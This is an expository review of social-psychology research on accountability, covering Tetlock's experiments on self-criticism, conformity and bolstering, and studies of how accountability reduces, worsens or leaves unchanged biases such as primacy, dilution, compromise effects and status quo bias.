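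The personality predictions mostly failed. Dogmatic people wrote somewhat simpler thoughts overall (a correlation of −0.21), but they were no more likely than others to bolster their views after committing themselves, and no less likely to criticise themselves when they faced an unknown audience. Socially anxious people were no more likely to shift their attitudes. Social anxiety was associated with more complex thinking before an unknown audience, and with simpler, more one-sided thinking in people who had committed themselves and expected a conservative audience. These were a couple of successes among many comparisons, each within a group of about 40, and would need to be replicated before anyone relied on them much. Tetlock and colleagues suggested that a better test would select people with very high and very low scores in advance.

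The best group in the experiment averaged 2.05 on a scale that goes up to 7, where a score of 2 marks the transition between seeing one side and seeing two. No participant's thoughts scored 7. If every passage had scored either 1 or 3, an average of 1.56 would mean that 28 per cent of passages recognised more than one side, and an average of 2.05 would mean that just over half did. After commitment, an unknown audience would have reduced the share from 32 per cent to about 20. Relative to how much individuals differed, the effect of an unknown audience before commitment was large, at roughly 0.9 standard deviations. In absolute terms, accountability led more people to mention an objection, but there is little sign that it led them to form the conditional, carefully weighed positions that a score of 5 or more describes.

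The sample's liberal leaning also affects how to read the scores. Participants listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, so a conservative thought usually appeared as a qualification in an otherwise liberal passage, which raises the complexity score. The number of conservative thoughts correlated with complexity at 0.34, and the number of liberal thoughts at only 0.07. A liberal who adopted a point or two from an expected conservative partner could therefore look rather like a self-critic. Before commitment, participants expecting a conservative audience listed thoughts as mixed as those of participants expecting an unknown audience (0.74 and 0.75 for one-sidedness), but less complex.

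The same mood may explain why resisting the audience's view went with more complex thinking in only one direction this time. Among participants expecting a liberal partner, those who kept to more conservative positions thought in more complex ways than those who agreed with the liberal. Liberals who held out against a conservative partner showed no more complexity than participants who took the conservative's side. On a mostly liberal campus, a conservative has probably heard the objections many times and had to find replies, while a liberal may seldom have needed any. Tetlock and colleagues preferred this kind of explanation to the idea that conservatives and liberals think in different styles.

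### Audiences that want opposite things

In both experiments, the person had one audience. Managers, ministers and negotiators often have several, and know their views well. Pleasing one audience displeases another, so conforming is no longer an easy solution.

In *Coping With Accountability Cross-Pressures* (2000), Melanie Green, Penny Visser and Tetlock examined how people respond when they must justify themselves to audiences that disagree with one another. They distinguished low-effort evasive tactics from high-effort searches for complex compromises. Suppose a university's professors want a dean to hire and its trustees want her to freeze all posts. She could evade the decision by setting up a working party and hoping the question goes away, or by referring it to the president. She could also work out a compromise, such as hiring only in departments with rising enrolment and reviewing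 the plan after two years. The compromise takes more thought and exposes her to criticism from both sides, but it gives her something to say to each of them.

Evasion is a further response, which the 1989 experiment did not allow. Participants had to mark a position on every scale and could not postpone the decision or hand it to somebody else. If they had been able to evade, fewer of them might have engaged in self-criticism. The lower levels of the integrative complexity score also do not reliably distinguish evasion from engagement with the question. A dean who says only that there are strong arguments on both sides recognises two perspectives and could score 3 while avoiding the question entirely. To score 5 she would have to say when one argument should prevail over the other, which is much harder to do evasively.

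People with many audiences are often not under cross-pressure. Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Conflictual Accountability*, surveyed the chief executives of public agencies in Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Almost all felt answerable to several important audiences, such as ministries, courts of audit, clients and regulators, but only about half thought these audiences expected conflicting things of them.

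Where expectations did conflict, Schillemans and colleagues found that agencies and their ministries had more contact and that both put more effort into gathering and digesting information before decisions, which resembles the high-effort response. Ministries also tried harder to control the agencies, and the agencies worked harder to build support among outside groups. Participants in a laboratory cannot seek allies in this way, which changes the audience instead of one's own mind. The survey measured associations, so it can't establish that the conflict caused the extra work. A contentious job might bring an agency both. Executives might also read more without reasoning in a more balanced way, since someone preparing for a fight has good reason to read a lot too.

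### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 1989 experiment, with all four audience conditions both before and after commitment. The experiment did reproduce the main results of the 1983 study, but Tetlock led both and they used much the same methods. Accountability in general has been studied widely, and Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) reviewed 266 experiments from 211 studies. Many of these concern auditors, negotiators or people judging job applicants, and a study of whether auditors become more careful need not compare the three responses. As late as 2022, a review called *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* cited only one study for the claim that people shift their attitudes mainly when they know a partner's views and have not yet committed themselves.

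The individual responses have more independent support than the full pattern. According to the same review, people who expected to interact with someone who disagreed with them moved towards that person's view. Ten years before the 1989 experiment, Frederick Fox and Barry Staw had found evidence of bolstering. Decision-makers in their study put more money into a failing policy when they had little job security and had to answer to a sceptical board.

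A test with working professionals suggests that conforming can begin before people reach a conclusion. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting about advertising copy with account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the groups they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. In Tetlock's experiments, a participant who wanted to agree with a liberal had to move a mark on a scale, whereas an account manager who wants to agree with a client can choose which research findings to bring up and may never have to state an opinion.

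## When accountability reduces bias

Preemptive self-criticism leads people to consider more objections, but this makes their judgements more accurate only if they were thinking too little to begin with. Tetlock therefore expects accountability to help when people make mistakes because they think too little, and when they already believe that their audience expects careful thought.

Suppose the member of the grants committee adds up an applicant's budget carelessly. If she expects questions about it, she will probably check the total, because she can add and knows the committee wants the right figure. But if she has never learned how little a pilot study with twelve participants can prove, expecting questions will not teach her. And if the chair admires quick, confident verdicts, being accountable to him may only encourage her to give one.

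Accountability is therefore most likely to reduce mistakes that people can correct without instruction once they look harder. In the 1980s Tetlock tested three of these: clinging to a first impression, overattribution and overconfidence. In each experiment, some participants expected to remain anonymous, some learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements, and some learned this only afterwards.

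### First impressions of a murder trial

Evidence should not count for more just because it comes first. Under Bayes' rule, a juror multiplies the odds of guilt by some number for each independent piece of evidence, and the order of multiplication does not change the product. If a fingerprint triples the odds of guilt and an alibi divides them by three, the juror should end up where she started, whichever she heard first. In practice, people's judgments often lean toward the early evidence, which psychologists call the primacy effect.

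In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock gave participants evidence from a simulated murder trial and varied whether the evidence against the defendant or for him came first. Participants with no audience showed the primacy effect, but those who knew in advance that they would have to justify their verdicts did not. According to Ruscio (2000), in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, accountability also improved their recall of the evidence. This suggests they were not just hedging, since a nervous person could avoid the primacy effect by giving a noncommittal verdict but would have no reason to remember more.

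Participants who learned only after reading the evidence that they would be accountable judged the case much as the anonymous participants did. Before giving a verdict, they could still have gone back over what they had read, but the early evidence kept its extra weight. Tetlock inferred that accountability had changed how people took in the evidence, not just what they were willing to say about it. A judge who waits until the closing speeches to tell jurors that they must give reasons may therefore be too late.

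### What an essay reveals about its author

Overattribution also looks like a failure to think long enough. Gilbert and Malone, who call it the correspondence bias, note that people make this mistake even when a logical analysis suggests they should not. A common explanation is that an observer first assumes, with little effort, that the behaviour reflects the person, and then adjusts for the situation, which takes more work. If people put too little effort into adjusting, accountability should make them adjust more.

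Tetlock tested this in *Accountability: A Social Check on the Fundamental Attribution Error* (1985). Participants read an essay that supported or opposed affirmative action and estimated what its author really thought. Some learned that the author had chosen which side to argue, and others that a researcher had assigned it. With the three accountability conditions, there were twelve groups.

An essay defending an assigned position is weak evidence of its writer's opinion, though perhaps not worthless, since it is easier to argue well for something one believes. Participants who did not have to justify their impressions to anyone inferred that writers agreed with their essays even when the position had been assigned. So did participants who learned only after reading that they would have to justify their impressions. Those who knew beforehand took much more account of whether the writer had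 been free to choose.

The closest later test comes from Belgium. In *Judgeability Concerns* (1999), Corneille, Leyens and colleagues asked when people feel entitled to judge someone at all. In their first study, 80 students learned that a researcher had required someone to write an essay against euthanasia or against closing British coal mines. Without seeing the essay, the students rated its author's real attitude from 1 (totally against) to 13 (totally in favour). The instructions invited them to circle the midpoint, 7, if they could not tell. Half believed their answers were confidential, while the others expected to explain them to a research director in a recorded interview.

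The researchers also varied how they described the study the author had taken part in. Earlier participants had thought that personality explains people's views on euthanasia and that social background explains their views on mine closures. A description that matched the topic, such as a personality study for the euthanasia essay, seemed to give students a basis for judging the author, although it told them nothing about that particular person. With a matching description, anonymous students put the author's attitude at about 3.5, averaged over the two topics, and accountable students put it at about 5.5. With a mismatched description, the averages were about 5.7 and 5.8, so accountability had hardly any error left to correct.

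The eight groups averaged only ten people each, but the pattern suggests that accountable people ask themselves whether they know enough to judge. In two further studies some participants did receive an essay, and for them the bias disappeared only when they were accountable and the description did not match the topic. People apparently treat an essay as sufficient grounds for an opinion, even when they expect to defend it. Participants in Tetlock's experiment also had an essay, yet accountability alone removed the bias. The studies differed in country, topics and audience, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

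### Confidence in predicting other people

People are also too sure of themselves. Accountability could help by making them less confident, or by making them better at recognising which of their judgements deserve confidence.

Researchers separate these by measuring calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Resolution is how well their confidence separates the judgements they get right from those they get wrong. Both can be calculated by grouping a person's predictions by stated confidence:

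calibration error = average of (confidence − share correct in that group)²

resolution = average of (share correct in that group − share correct overall)²

Each average runs over all the person's predictions, so larger groups count for more. A good forecaster has a low calibration error and high resolution. Imagine three people who each make 100 predictions and get 70 right:

| Forecaster | Stated confidence | Share correct | Calibration error | Resolution |
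|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% on all 100 | 70% | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ben | 70% on all 100 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Clara | 90% on 50, 50% on the other 50 | 90% and 50% | 0 | 0.04 |

Anna is overconfident. She could become as well calibrated as Ben by lowering her confidence in every answer by 20 points, without learning anything about the people or events she is predicting. To match Clara, she would have to work out which of her predictions are little better than guesses. An audience could therefore eliminate overconfidence just by making people more cautious, without making them better at telling which of their predictions are reliable.

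In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants how real people had answered 16 items from the Personality Research Form, a true-or-false questionnaire, and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 16 others. Participants who learned beforehand that they would have to justify their responses reported more appropriate confidence than anonymous participants or those who learned afterwards. They also made more accurate predictions and formed more integratively complex impressions of the test-takers. Timidity could explain the change in confidence but not the gains in accuracy and complexity, since reporting less confidence doesn't make predictions more accurate.

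Ruscio's clinical-prediction experiment is a harder test. He recruited 112 undergraduates and analysed data from 106. Each judged 100 real cases from a study at a Boston veterans' hospital, using a man's results on scales of a standard personality test to predict his score, from 0 to 19, on an inventory of antisocial behaviour. Everyone had two fairly good predictors. Some received two more good ones, others three or six weak ones, and the rest none. The instructions identified the weak predictors. For each case, participants gave a best guess and a range that they were 75 per cent sure contained the true score. Ruscio promised half of them confidentiality, and the other half expected to justify their strategy to their peers in a taped discussion.

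All participants were overconfident. The typical participant's ranges contained the true score 38 per cent of the time, and even the best participant managed only 62 per cent. Accountable participants did significantly better on this measure when all their predictors were good, but not when weak predictors were added.

Accountability did not make the predictions more accurate either. The participants had probably not been careless, since they combined the predictors very consistently from one case to the next and their accuracy was far above chance. Their predictions typically correlated 0.40 with the actual scores, compared with 0.52 for a formula with the best possible weights, 0.48 for one that weighted every predictor equally, and 0.43 for one that Ruscio tested on cases he had not used to fit it. If carelessness did not cause this gap, Tetlock's account gives no reason to expect extra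 effort to close it.

The ranges also look more like Anna's confidence than Clara's. For the typical participant, the width of the range had almost no correlation with the size of the error (−0.01), so people were no less certain about the cases they got badly wrong. Ruscio gives this figure for all participants together, so accountability could still have improved resolution slightly. But wider ranges on every case would be enough to explain the benefit he found.

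Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the trial, essay or personality-test experiments. Ruscio modelled his accountability condition on Tetlock's but changed the task. He also left out the group that learns of its accountability afterwards, because Tetlock had already found that late accountability made no difference. Corneille and colleagues told their accountable participants at the outset. So the claim that late accountability fails to correct these errors rests largely on Tetlock's own experiments, which all used much the same procedure.

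### Failing investments, negotiations and self-assessment

Other researchers have found that accountability can reduce other kinds of mistakes. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw studied people who had backed a product, learned that it was doing badly, and then had to decide how much more to spend on it. Participants spent less on the failing product when they expected others to judge how they had made the decision rather than how it turned out. In the social contingency model, people who have already committed themselves usually turn to defensive bolstering. Apparently these participants could change course without embarrassment because they had a chance to look like sound decision-makers.

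In negotiations, people often assume that whatever one side gains the other must lose, and fail to notice where the two sides' interests are compatible. Leigh Thompson found in 1995 research that people perceived these interests more accurately when they expected to answer for how objectively they had judged them. The audience's expectations were explicit, so people knew they should be fair-minded, and accountability gave them a reason to make the effort.

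Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), tested whether accountability reduces people's tendency to flatter themselves. In four experiments with 424 students in all, participants wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars or, in the later experiments, Saturn, then graded their own work for qualities such as clarity and logic. Accountable students expected to defend their grades to a reader they had never met, usually a graduate student who had won prizes for writing. Their grades were lower than those of students with no audience in every experiment. The gap was largest in the second, where students with no audience averaged between a B+ and an A− (9.43 on an 11-point scale) and accountable students averaged just under a B (7.71). The gap appeared whether the reader was a prize-winning graduate student or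 a pupil at the local high school.

The later experiments tested which part of accountability mattered. In the third, some students had to justify their grades in writing but anonymously. They averaged 7.94, not significantly different from the 8.27 of students with no audience, while students who would defend their grades under their own names averaged 7.21. Having to give reasons made little difference unless someone could connect them to the student. Of the 49 anonymous students who answered a question about whether they had to justify their grades, 21 did not think they did, which weakens the comparison. However, the differences in grades remained when the researchers controlled for the answers to that question.

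In the fourth experiment, the reader was either very judgemental or very relaxed. Accountable students gave themselves an average of 6.37 when the reader was judgemental and 7.78 when the reader was relaxed. A judgemental reader had no such effect on students who were not accountable, who averaged 8.08. Sedikides and colleagues also found that students thought more about their weaknesses as writers when they expected a judgemental reader.

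These results are good evidence that people lower their opinion of their own work when someone may challenge it. They are weaker evidence that accountability reduces bias, because a lower grade is not necessarily more accurate. Nobody independent graded the essays, so a student who gave an excellent page a B out of modesty would count as less biased. Students may also have kept their high opinion and lowered the grades only to avoid seeming conceited.

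### The conditions for improvement

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability most reliably produces self-critical, effortful thought when six conditions hold. Four already appear in the social contingency model: people learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, they do not know the audience's views, and the audience is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask. Lerner and Tetlock added that the audience must be interested in accuracy and care more about how people reach a judgement than about which one they reach.

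Even then, more careful thought reduces bias only if the bias came from inattention and people can correct it without special training. Ruscio's participants seem to have run into this limit, since they could not have discovered the best weights for a set of personality scales by concentrating harder.

An experimenter can arrange all six conditions in a few minutes by promising a meeting with an intelligent stranger. Workplaces seldom meet all six. Demands for an explanation usually come after something has gone wrong, and by then the people responsible have long since taken their positions. Employees learn what their managers like. Managers tend to ask about results because results are easier to see than reasoning. A constituency such as a union or a party may care more about loyalty than accuracy.

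Some of the conditions also conflict. An audience that knows a subject well usually has opinions about it, and people can often find out what those opinions are. An audience with a legitimate reason to ask often has a stake in the answer, and so finds it hard to care only about the reasoning. The grants committee member could easily find someone with no known view of her favourite application, but that person may not know enough about the field to catch her mistakes.

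Even if the six conditions were independent, they would rarely all hold at once. If each held 70 per cent of the time, all six would hold together about 12 per cent of the time (0.7⁶). In the interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that designing a helpful form of accountability takes some patience, and that people must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. That is much harder to achieve with a civil servant whose earlier memos are on file than with a student who has never met the audience.

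In *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) returned to the question of when accountability improves judgement. They found two seemingly straightforward answers inadequate and proposed a framework for predicting whether accountability will reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Its factors concern individuals, their relationships and institutions. The committee member might fail to improve because she lacks the statistical training, because she knows what the chair wants, or because the committee asks for reasons only after the vote. Each problem would need a different remedy, and making her more accountable would not fix any of them.

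With this many conditions, researchers can nearly always explain a disappointing result by finding one that was missing. They can avoid this by deciding beforehand which conditions a study meets and varying them separately, but that quickly requires large samples. An experiment that crossed all six would need 64 groups, or some 2,560 participants at about 40 per group, the group size in the 1989 experiment.

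## When accountability worsens bias or changes nothing

An audience can lead people to look for more considerations, which helps only when there is something useful to find. Suppose the committee member is predicting whether an applicant's next project will finish on time. Her one good clue is that his last three did, and she also has a page of irrelevant facts about him. Because she expects questions, she searches the page for anything that might matter and becomes less sure of a prediction that she was right to make.

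### How irrelevant facts weaken a good clue

The dilution effect is the tendency to make weaker predictions from a useful clue when irrelevant facts come with it. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated it in 1981. People who learned that a student studied 3 or 31 hours a week made strong predictions about his grades. When they also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants he kept, their predictions moved towards the average.

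Under Bayes' rule, a fact is irrelevant if it is equally likely whichever answer is true. If good and bad students are equally likely to own four plants, learning about the plants should not change the odds. Nisbett and colleagues attributed the influence of such facts to the representativeness heuristic. A student who rarely studies strongly resembles the typical student with poor grades. If the student also keeps plants and plays tennis, the resemblance is weaker because those features aren't part of the type.

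Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, expected accountability to worsen the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information on a judgment. Accountable people consider more information, which helps those who would otherwise stop at a first impression but harms those who have one good clue among several useless ones.

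They randomly assigned 160 undergraduates to 16 groups of 10. Each participant predicted the grade point average of Robert, a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 11, how likely a psychotherapy patient called David was to be a child abuser. Some learned that David had violent sadomasochistic fantasies and a serious drinking problem, others that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a neighbourhood school.

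A quarter of the participants received only these clues. Another quarter also received irrelevant facts (Robert was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month; David had an IQ of 110 and liked to tell jokes). The rest also received relevant evidence that either supported or contradicted the original clue. For example, some who knew that Robert studied 31 hours a week also learned that he found his courses extremely interesting, while others learned that he found most of them boring.

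At least 80 per cent of an earlier group of students had rated each of Tetlock and Boettger's irrelevant facts useless for the prediction. A second group confirmed that the facts were still useless in combination, and a third that they did not suggest an average person. The third check matters because if playing tennis suggested an average student, it would be sensible to move the prediction towards the average.

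Before seeing any evidence, half of the participants learned that their answers were confidential and untraceable. The others expected a taped interview about the types of information people use to form impressions. Everyone spent five minutes writing down thoughts about each person before making a prediction. The experimenters told them that they might not find the information useful and that, if so, they should give the average answer, which was 3.0 for Robert and 6 for David.

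The table shows how far the average prediction was from those two values. Each figure covers 20 people, combining participants whose clue pointed up with those whose clue pointed down.

| Information | Robert's grades, no audience | Robert's grades, accountable | David's risk, no audience | David's risk, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Clue and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
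| Clue and contradicting evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Clue and supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts reduced the distance between predictions and the average by 45 per cent for Robert and 38 per cent for David when participants had no audience, and by 82 per cent for both when participants were accountable. An accountable participant who knew only that Robert studied 31 hours a week would typically have predicted grades of about 3.6, compared with about 3.1 for one who also knew about the tennis. For both Robert and David, chance alone would produce an increase in dilution this large less than one time in 20, although the two results are not independent because the same people judged both.

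A simple averaging rule shows how giving weight to every fact could produce this. Suppose the clue alone justifies a prediction 0.6 above the average, and four irrelevant facts each point to the average itself. Someone who gives each irrelevant fact a fifth of the clue's weight will predict 0.6 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 0.33 above the average. Someone who gives every fact equal weight will predict 0.6 ÷ 5, or 0.12 above it. These weights were chosen to resemble the results, so the match is not evidence that people average this way, but the example shows how a conscientious person can predict worse than a careless one.

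### Caution and complexity as explanations

Accountability did not make predictions more moderate, which is evidence against the idea that accountable people just avoid extreme answers because they are harder to defend. With only the clue, accountable participants' predictions were no more moderate than those of participants with no audience. With supporting evidence, their predictions were more extreme, at 0.78 against 0.67 for Robert and 3.65 against 2.65 for David. Accountable participants did, however, report slightly less confidence in their predictions.

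Accountability also did not make participants better at telling useful information from useless. Accountable participants moved almost as close to the average after reading that Robert played tennis (0.11) as after reading evidence that contradicted the clue (0.08). In David's case, participants with no audience distinguished the two much better. They stayed 1.45 from the average after irrelevant facts and 0.15 after contradicting evidence, compared with 0.45 and 0.25 for accountable participants.

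The participants' written thoughts show how they used irrelevant facts to predict Robert's grades. One decided that Robert was emotionally unstable, and so likely to do badly, because he had never dated anyone for more than two months. Another thought his cheerfulness was a sign that he was superficial. A third thought his occasional tennis showed he had energy, which would help his grades.

Tetlock and Boettger's own explanation was integrative complexity. Accountable participants who received irrelevant facts wrote more complex descriptions (2.10 against 1.50 for Robert, and 2.10 against 1.60 for David), and in that condition, greater complexity went with more moderate predictions (a correlation of −0.46 for each case). With supporting evidence, complexity tended to go with more extreme predictions, so complex thinking was not simply hedging.

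This explanation received only partial support. Among participants who had read irrelevant facts, controlling for complexity weakened the correlation between accountability and the extremity of predictions from −0.36 to −0.21 for Robert and from −0.35 to −0.23 for David. With that control, the extra dilution under accountability remained significant for Robert and narrowly missed significance for David. Among participants with no audience, complexity had little to do with dilution, so the ordinary effect probably has some other cause. Tetlock and Boettger also measured complexity without varying it, so the causation may run the other way. Someone who had already decided that Robert was hard to predict would naturally write a more mixed description of him.

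### Irrelevant facts as part of a conversation

Tetlock and Boettger doubted that dilution was simply a mistake. Participants may have assumed that what the researcher told them was relevant, following a norm of ordinary conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice. The accountable participants had a special reason to follow it, because they expected an interview about the information people use and would have had little to talk about if they had ignored most of the sheet. On this reading, accountability strengthened a conversational norm as well as a bias. Tetlock and Boettger predicted that the effect would disappear if the extra facts were absurd, such as news of methane storms on Jupiter, because nobody could connect them with a student's grades and the researcher would seem irrational.

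*The dilution effect: Judgmental bias, conversational convention, or a bit of both?* (Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger, 1996) tested the conversational reading by varying whether participants could assume that the information was relevant. Accountability increased dilution, as before, when they could make that assumption. When the instructions ruled it out, accountable participants no longer showed the effect, but participants with no audience still did. Accountable people seem to have used the irrelevant facts because they thought the audience expected it, and stopped when they learned otherwise. People with no audience had less reason to pay attention to the instructions, and whatever dilutes their judgement in private still affected them.

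Later researchers have argued over whether conversational habits explain the dilution effect. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, warned half of their participants that some of the information might not be relevant, and those participants did not show the effect. But the warning also tells people how to avoid the mistake, so it might work even if conversational habits did not cause it. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found at best weak support for the conversational explanation. He also pointed out that dilution occurs outside the laboratory, for example among auditors, who have to allow for the possibility that a client is trying to deceive them. He preferred a motivational explanation, and Igou (2007) set out its limits in a reply, *Additional thoughts on conversational and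 motivational sources of the dilution effect*.

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to remove the researcher as the apparent source of the evidence by attributing it to witnesses in some conditions. Participants read about a killing in Paris and estimated the probability that the defendant had assaulted the victim, before and after reading further evidence. The relevant evidence was that he had quarrelled with the victim over drugs and threatened him. The irrelevant evidence was that he took long strides and wore bright clothes. Among the 185 people analysed, the relevant evidence alone raised the average estimate by about 9 points out of 100 when it had no named source and by about 7 when it came from a witness. With the irrelevant evidence added, the estimate rose by about 5 points with no named source and fell by about 1 with witnesses.

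Madsen and colleagues conclude that dilution does not depend on conversation, but a trial has conversational rules of its own. A juror might well wonder why anyone called the witness who described the defendant's clothes. In the researchers' second study, with 100 participants, people expected the irrelevant testimony to weaken a jury's belief in the defendant's guilt only if it came from an unreliable witness. That finding is easier to explain if people treat testimony as something a particular person has chosen to say. None of the participants expected to justify their answers, so the study is evidence about dilution, not about Tetlock's claim that accountability makes it worse.

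### Choosing what is easiest to justify

Accountability can also affect choices between options. Suppose the committee needs a projector, and the member is torn between one that costs £300 and scores 60 for picture quality and one that costs £500 and scores 80. The shop then offers a third, at £700 with a score of 90. More people will now choose the £500 model because it is in the middle. This is called the compromise effect. If the third model instead costs £550 and scores 75, it is worse than the £500 model on both price and quality, but better than the £300 model on quality. Again, more people will choose the £500 model, and this is called the attraction effect. Neither addition changes the original two projectors, and in standard economic theory adding an option should never increase the share of people who choose an existing one.

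In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option with the best reasons behind it. He studied the attraction effect, in which people favor an option that is clearly superior to another in the set, and the compromise effect, in which they favor a middle option. Both effects tended to be stronger in people who expected to justify their decisions to others. Choosing these options was also associated with more elaborate and difficult decisions, so people were not just avoiding effort.

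The compromise is the easier of the two choices to defend. If the member does not know whether her colleagues care more about price or quality, the worst they can object to in the £500 projector is £200 of extra spending or 10 points of lost quality. With the cheapest, they could object to 30 points of lost quality, and with the most expensive, to about £400 of extra spending. She may not get the projector she would have liked best, but guarding against the worst objection is reasonable when she has to answer to all of her colleagues.

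The attraction effect looks more like an error. The £550 model gives her a ready argument for the £500 one ("it's cheaper and better than that"), but that is irrelevant to whether she should spend £300 or £500. A sharp colleague would notice this, so the argument is a good defence only against people who don't think about it for long.

### Avoiding unknown odds

In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, a person wins a prize by naming a colour and then drawing a ball of that colour from a bag. One bag contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. Most people prefer the first bag because they dislike unknown odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. But tossing a coin to decide which colour to name guarantees an even chance with the second bag, so there is no reason to pay more for the first.

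Curley, Yates and Abrams found in 1986 that people were more likely to avoid a bet with unknown odds when they expected others to evaluate their choice. The likely reason is that, although the chance of losing is the same, a loss on a bet with known odds can be put down to bad luck, while someone who loses on the other bet has to explain why they bet on something they knew nothing about.

A committee member faces a similar choice between an applicant with a middling record and a newcomer whom she thinks equally likely to succeed. If the newcomer fails, colleagues will question her judgement. Choosing the known applicant therefore protects her, provided that her colleagues really do judge that way. The funder loses little in a single round. It loses more over many rounds because, unlike a choice between Ellsberg's bags, backing newcomers lets the committee learn which of them are good.

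### When change creates victims

The conflict between a good decision and a safe one is strongest when lives are at stake. In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. They varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants were accountable for their decisions.

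People accepted the drug more readily when its benefits were greater and its side effects less likely. They tolerated the least risk when the drug was not yet on sale and they had to answer for the decision. Accountable people who faced a new drug with moderate or high risks were especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to somebody else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill. They also thought about the problem in more complex ways, so complex thinking and evasion can go together, since someone may want somebody else to make a trade-off because they understand it well.

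Tetlock and Boettger propose that loss aversion and blame avoidance reinforce each other. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, can operate even in private. To illustrate blame avoidance with invented figures, suppose a drug would save 500 people a year and kill 50. If a regulator approves it, the 50 can be identified, and their families will perhaps sue. If she rejects it, 500 people die of their disease, and few of their relatives will ever connect the deaths with her. Rejecting the drug protects her from blame whenever the public blames her more than ten times as much for a death she caused as for one she failed to prevent. If the drug is already on sale, the same difference in blame gives her a reason to leave it there, because she would be blamed for the deaths caused by withdrawing it.

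A regulator's choice under accountability can be quite rational as self-protection. The regulator may also have correctly judged what the public believes. *Norms against voting for coerced reform* (Baron and Jurney, 1993) found that people sometimes refused to support reforms they agreed would make things better, explaining that the reform would harm some group, take away a right or distribute its burdens unfairly. These people had no official decision to be blamed for, and they seem to have thought that a net benefit was not enough. A regulator who answers to such a public has some reason to think so too.

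This defence has limits. To reject the drug on moral grounds, and not just prudential ones, the regulator would have to think that causing a death is more than ten times as bad as failing to prevent one. Some people may believe that, but they should be able to say so when asked. Putting off the decision is harder to justify, since patients die during the delay just as they would after a refusal. And if her aim is to avoid blame, she is protecting herself by exposing the people she serves to harm. Whether to call her choice a bias therefore depends partly on whose interests the standard should reflect.

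### Errors that accountability leaves alone

Other studies, including Simonson and Nye (1992), have found that accountability does little to correct neglect of base rates (such as the proportion of engineers in a group), insensitivity to sample size, the conjunction fallacy or preference reversals.

Self-criticism works by bringing an objection to mind, so the model predicts that accountability won't improve judgment when people have no intuition that would supply one. Sample size is an example. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 problems, a large hospital has about 45 births a day and a small one about 15, and participants judged which would record more days on which over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. More than half thought the numbers would be about the same. This would happen on about 15 per cent of days at the small hospital and only 7 per cent at the large one, because the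 percentage of boys varies more in small samples. Someone who has never learned this can prepare at length to justify an answer without thinking of it. The audience probably doesn't know it either, so the person feels no need to defend the wrong answer.

People may also have two intuitions that conflict. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge that a woman with a history of political activism is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Many people can see the logic when somebody points it out, but the more detailed description still sounds more like her, and an accountable person can give that as a reason for the judgment.

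Base-rate problems present a similar conflict, because the proportion of engineers and the description of the person both seem relevant. Schwarz (1993) applies the conversational argument here too. If accountability makes people take both kinds of information more seriously, the two changes could cancel out and leave the average answer unchanged.

Preference reversals occur when people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. Offered a choice between a 90 per cent chance of £10 and a 10 per cent chance of £90, each worth £9 on average, many people choose the first because they will probably win. But when they have to name the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble, they ask more for the second because the prize is so large. Each answer is easy to justify separately. People would have to compare the two to see the inconsistency, and they have no reason to compare them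 when an audience asks about one answer at a time.

These null results are weaker evidence than they look, since a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. With 20 people in each group, a study has only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Researchers could check whether people lacked the right intuition by asking a separate group beforehand to explain their answers.

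Another test is to combine accountability with training. If people get the hospital problem wrong because they don't know how sample size works, a short lesson should make accountability useful, and people given both should improve more than people given only the lesson. For the conjunction fallacy, most people already have the right intuition, so the lesson would have to persuade them to trust it over the more vivid one.

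## Accountability for process and for outcomes in organisations

In most of the experiments so far, the audience wanted to hear people's reasons, but employers often care more about results. An audience judges how someone reached a decision under process accountability, and how the decision turned out under outcome accountability. The grants committee's funder could ask the member to show that she weighed every application against the published criteria, or wait five years and count how many of her chosen projects succeeded.

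### The case for each kind

The funder wants successful projects, but results are an imperfect guide to people's judgement because they depend partly on luck. Suppose 60 per cent of the projects the member picks succeed, against 50 per cent of a colleague's. After five grants each, there is about an even chance that the colleague's record will be at least as good as hers, so a funder that rewards success will often reward the weaker judge.

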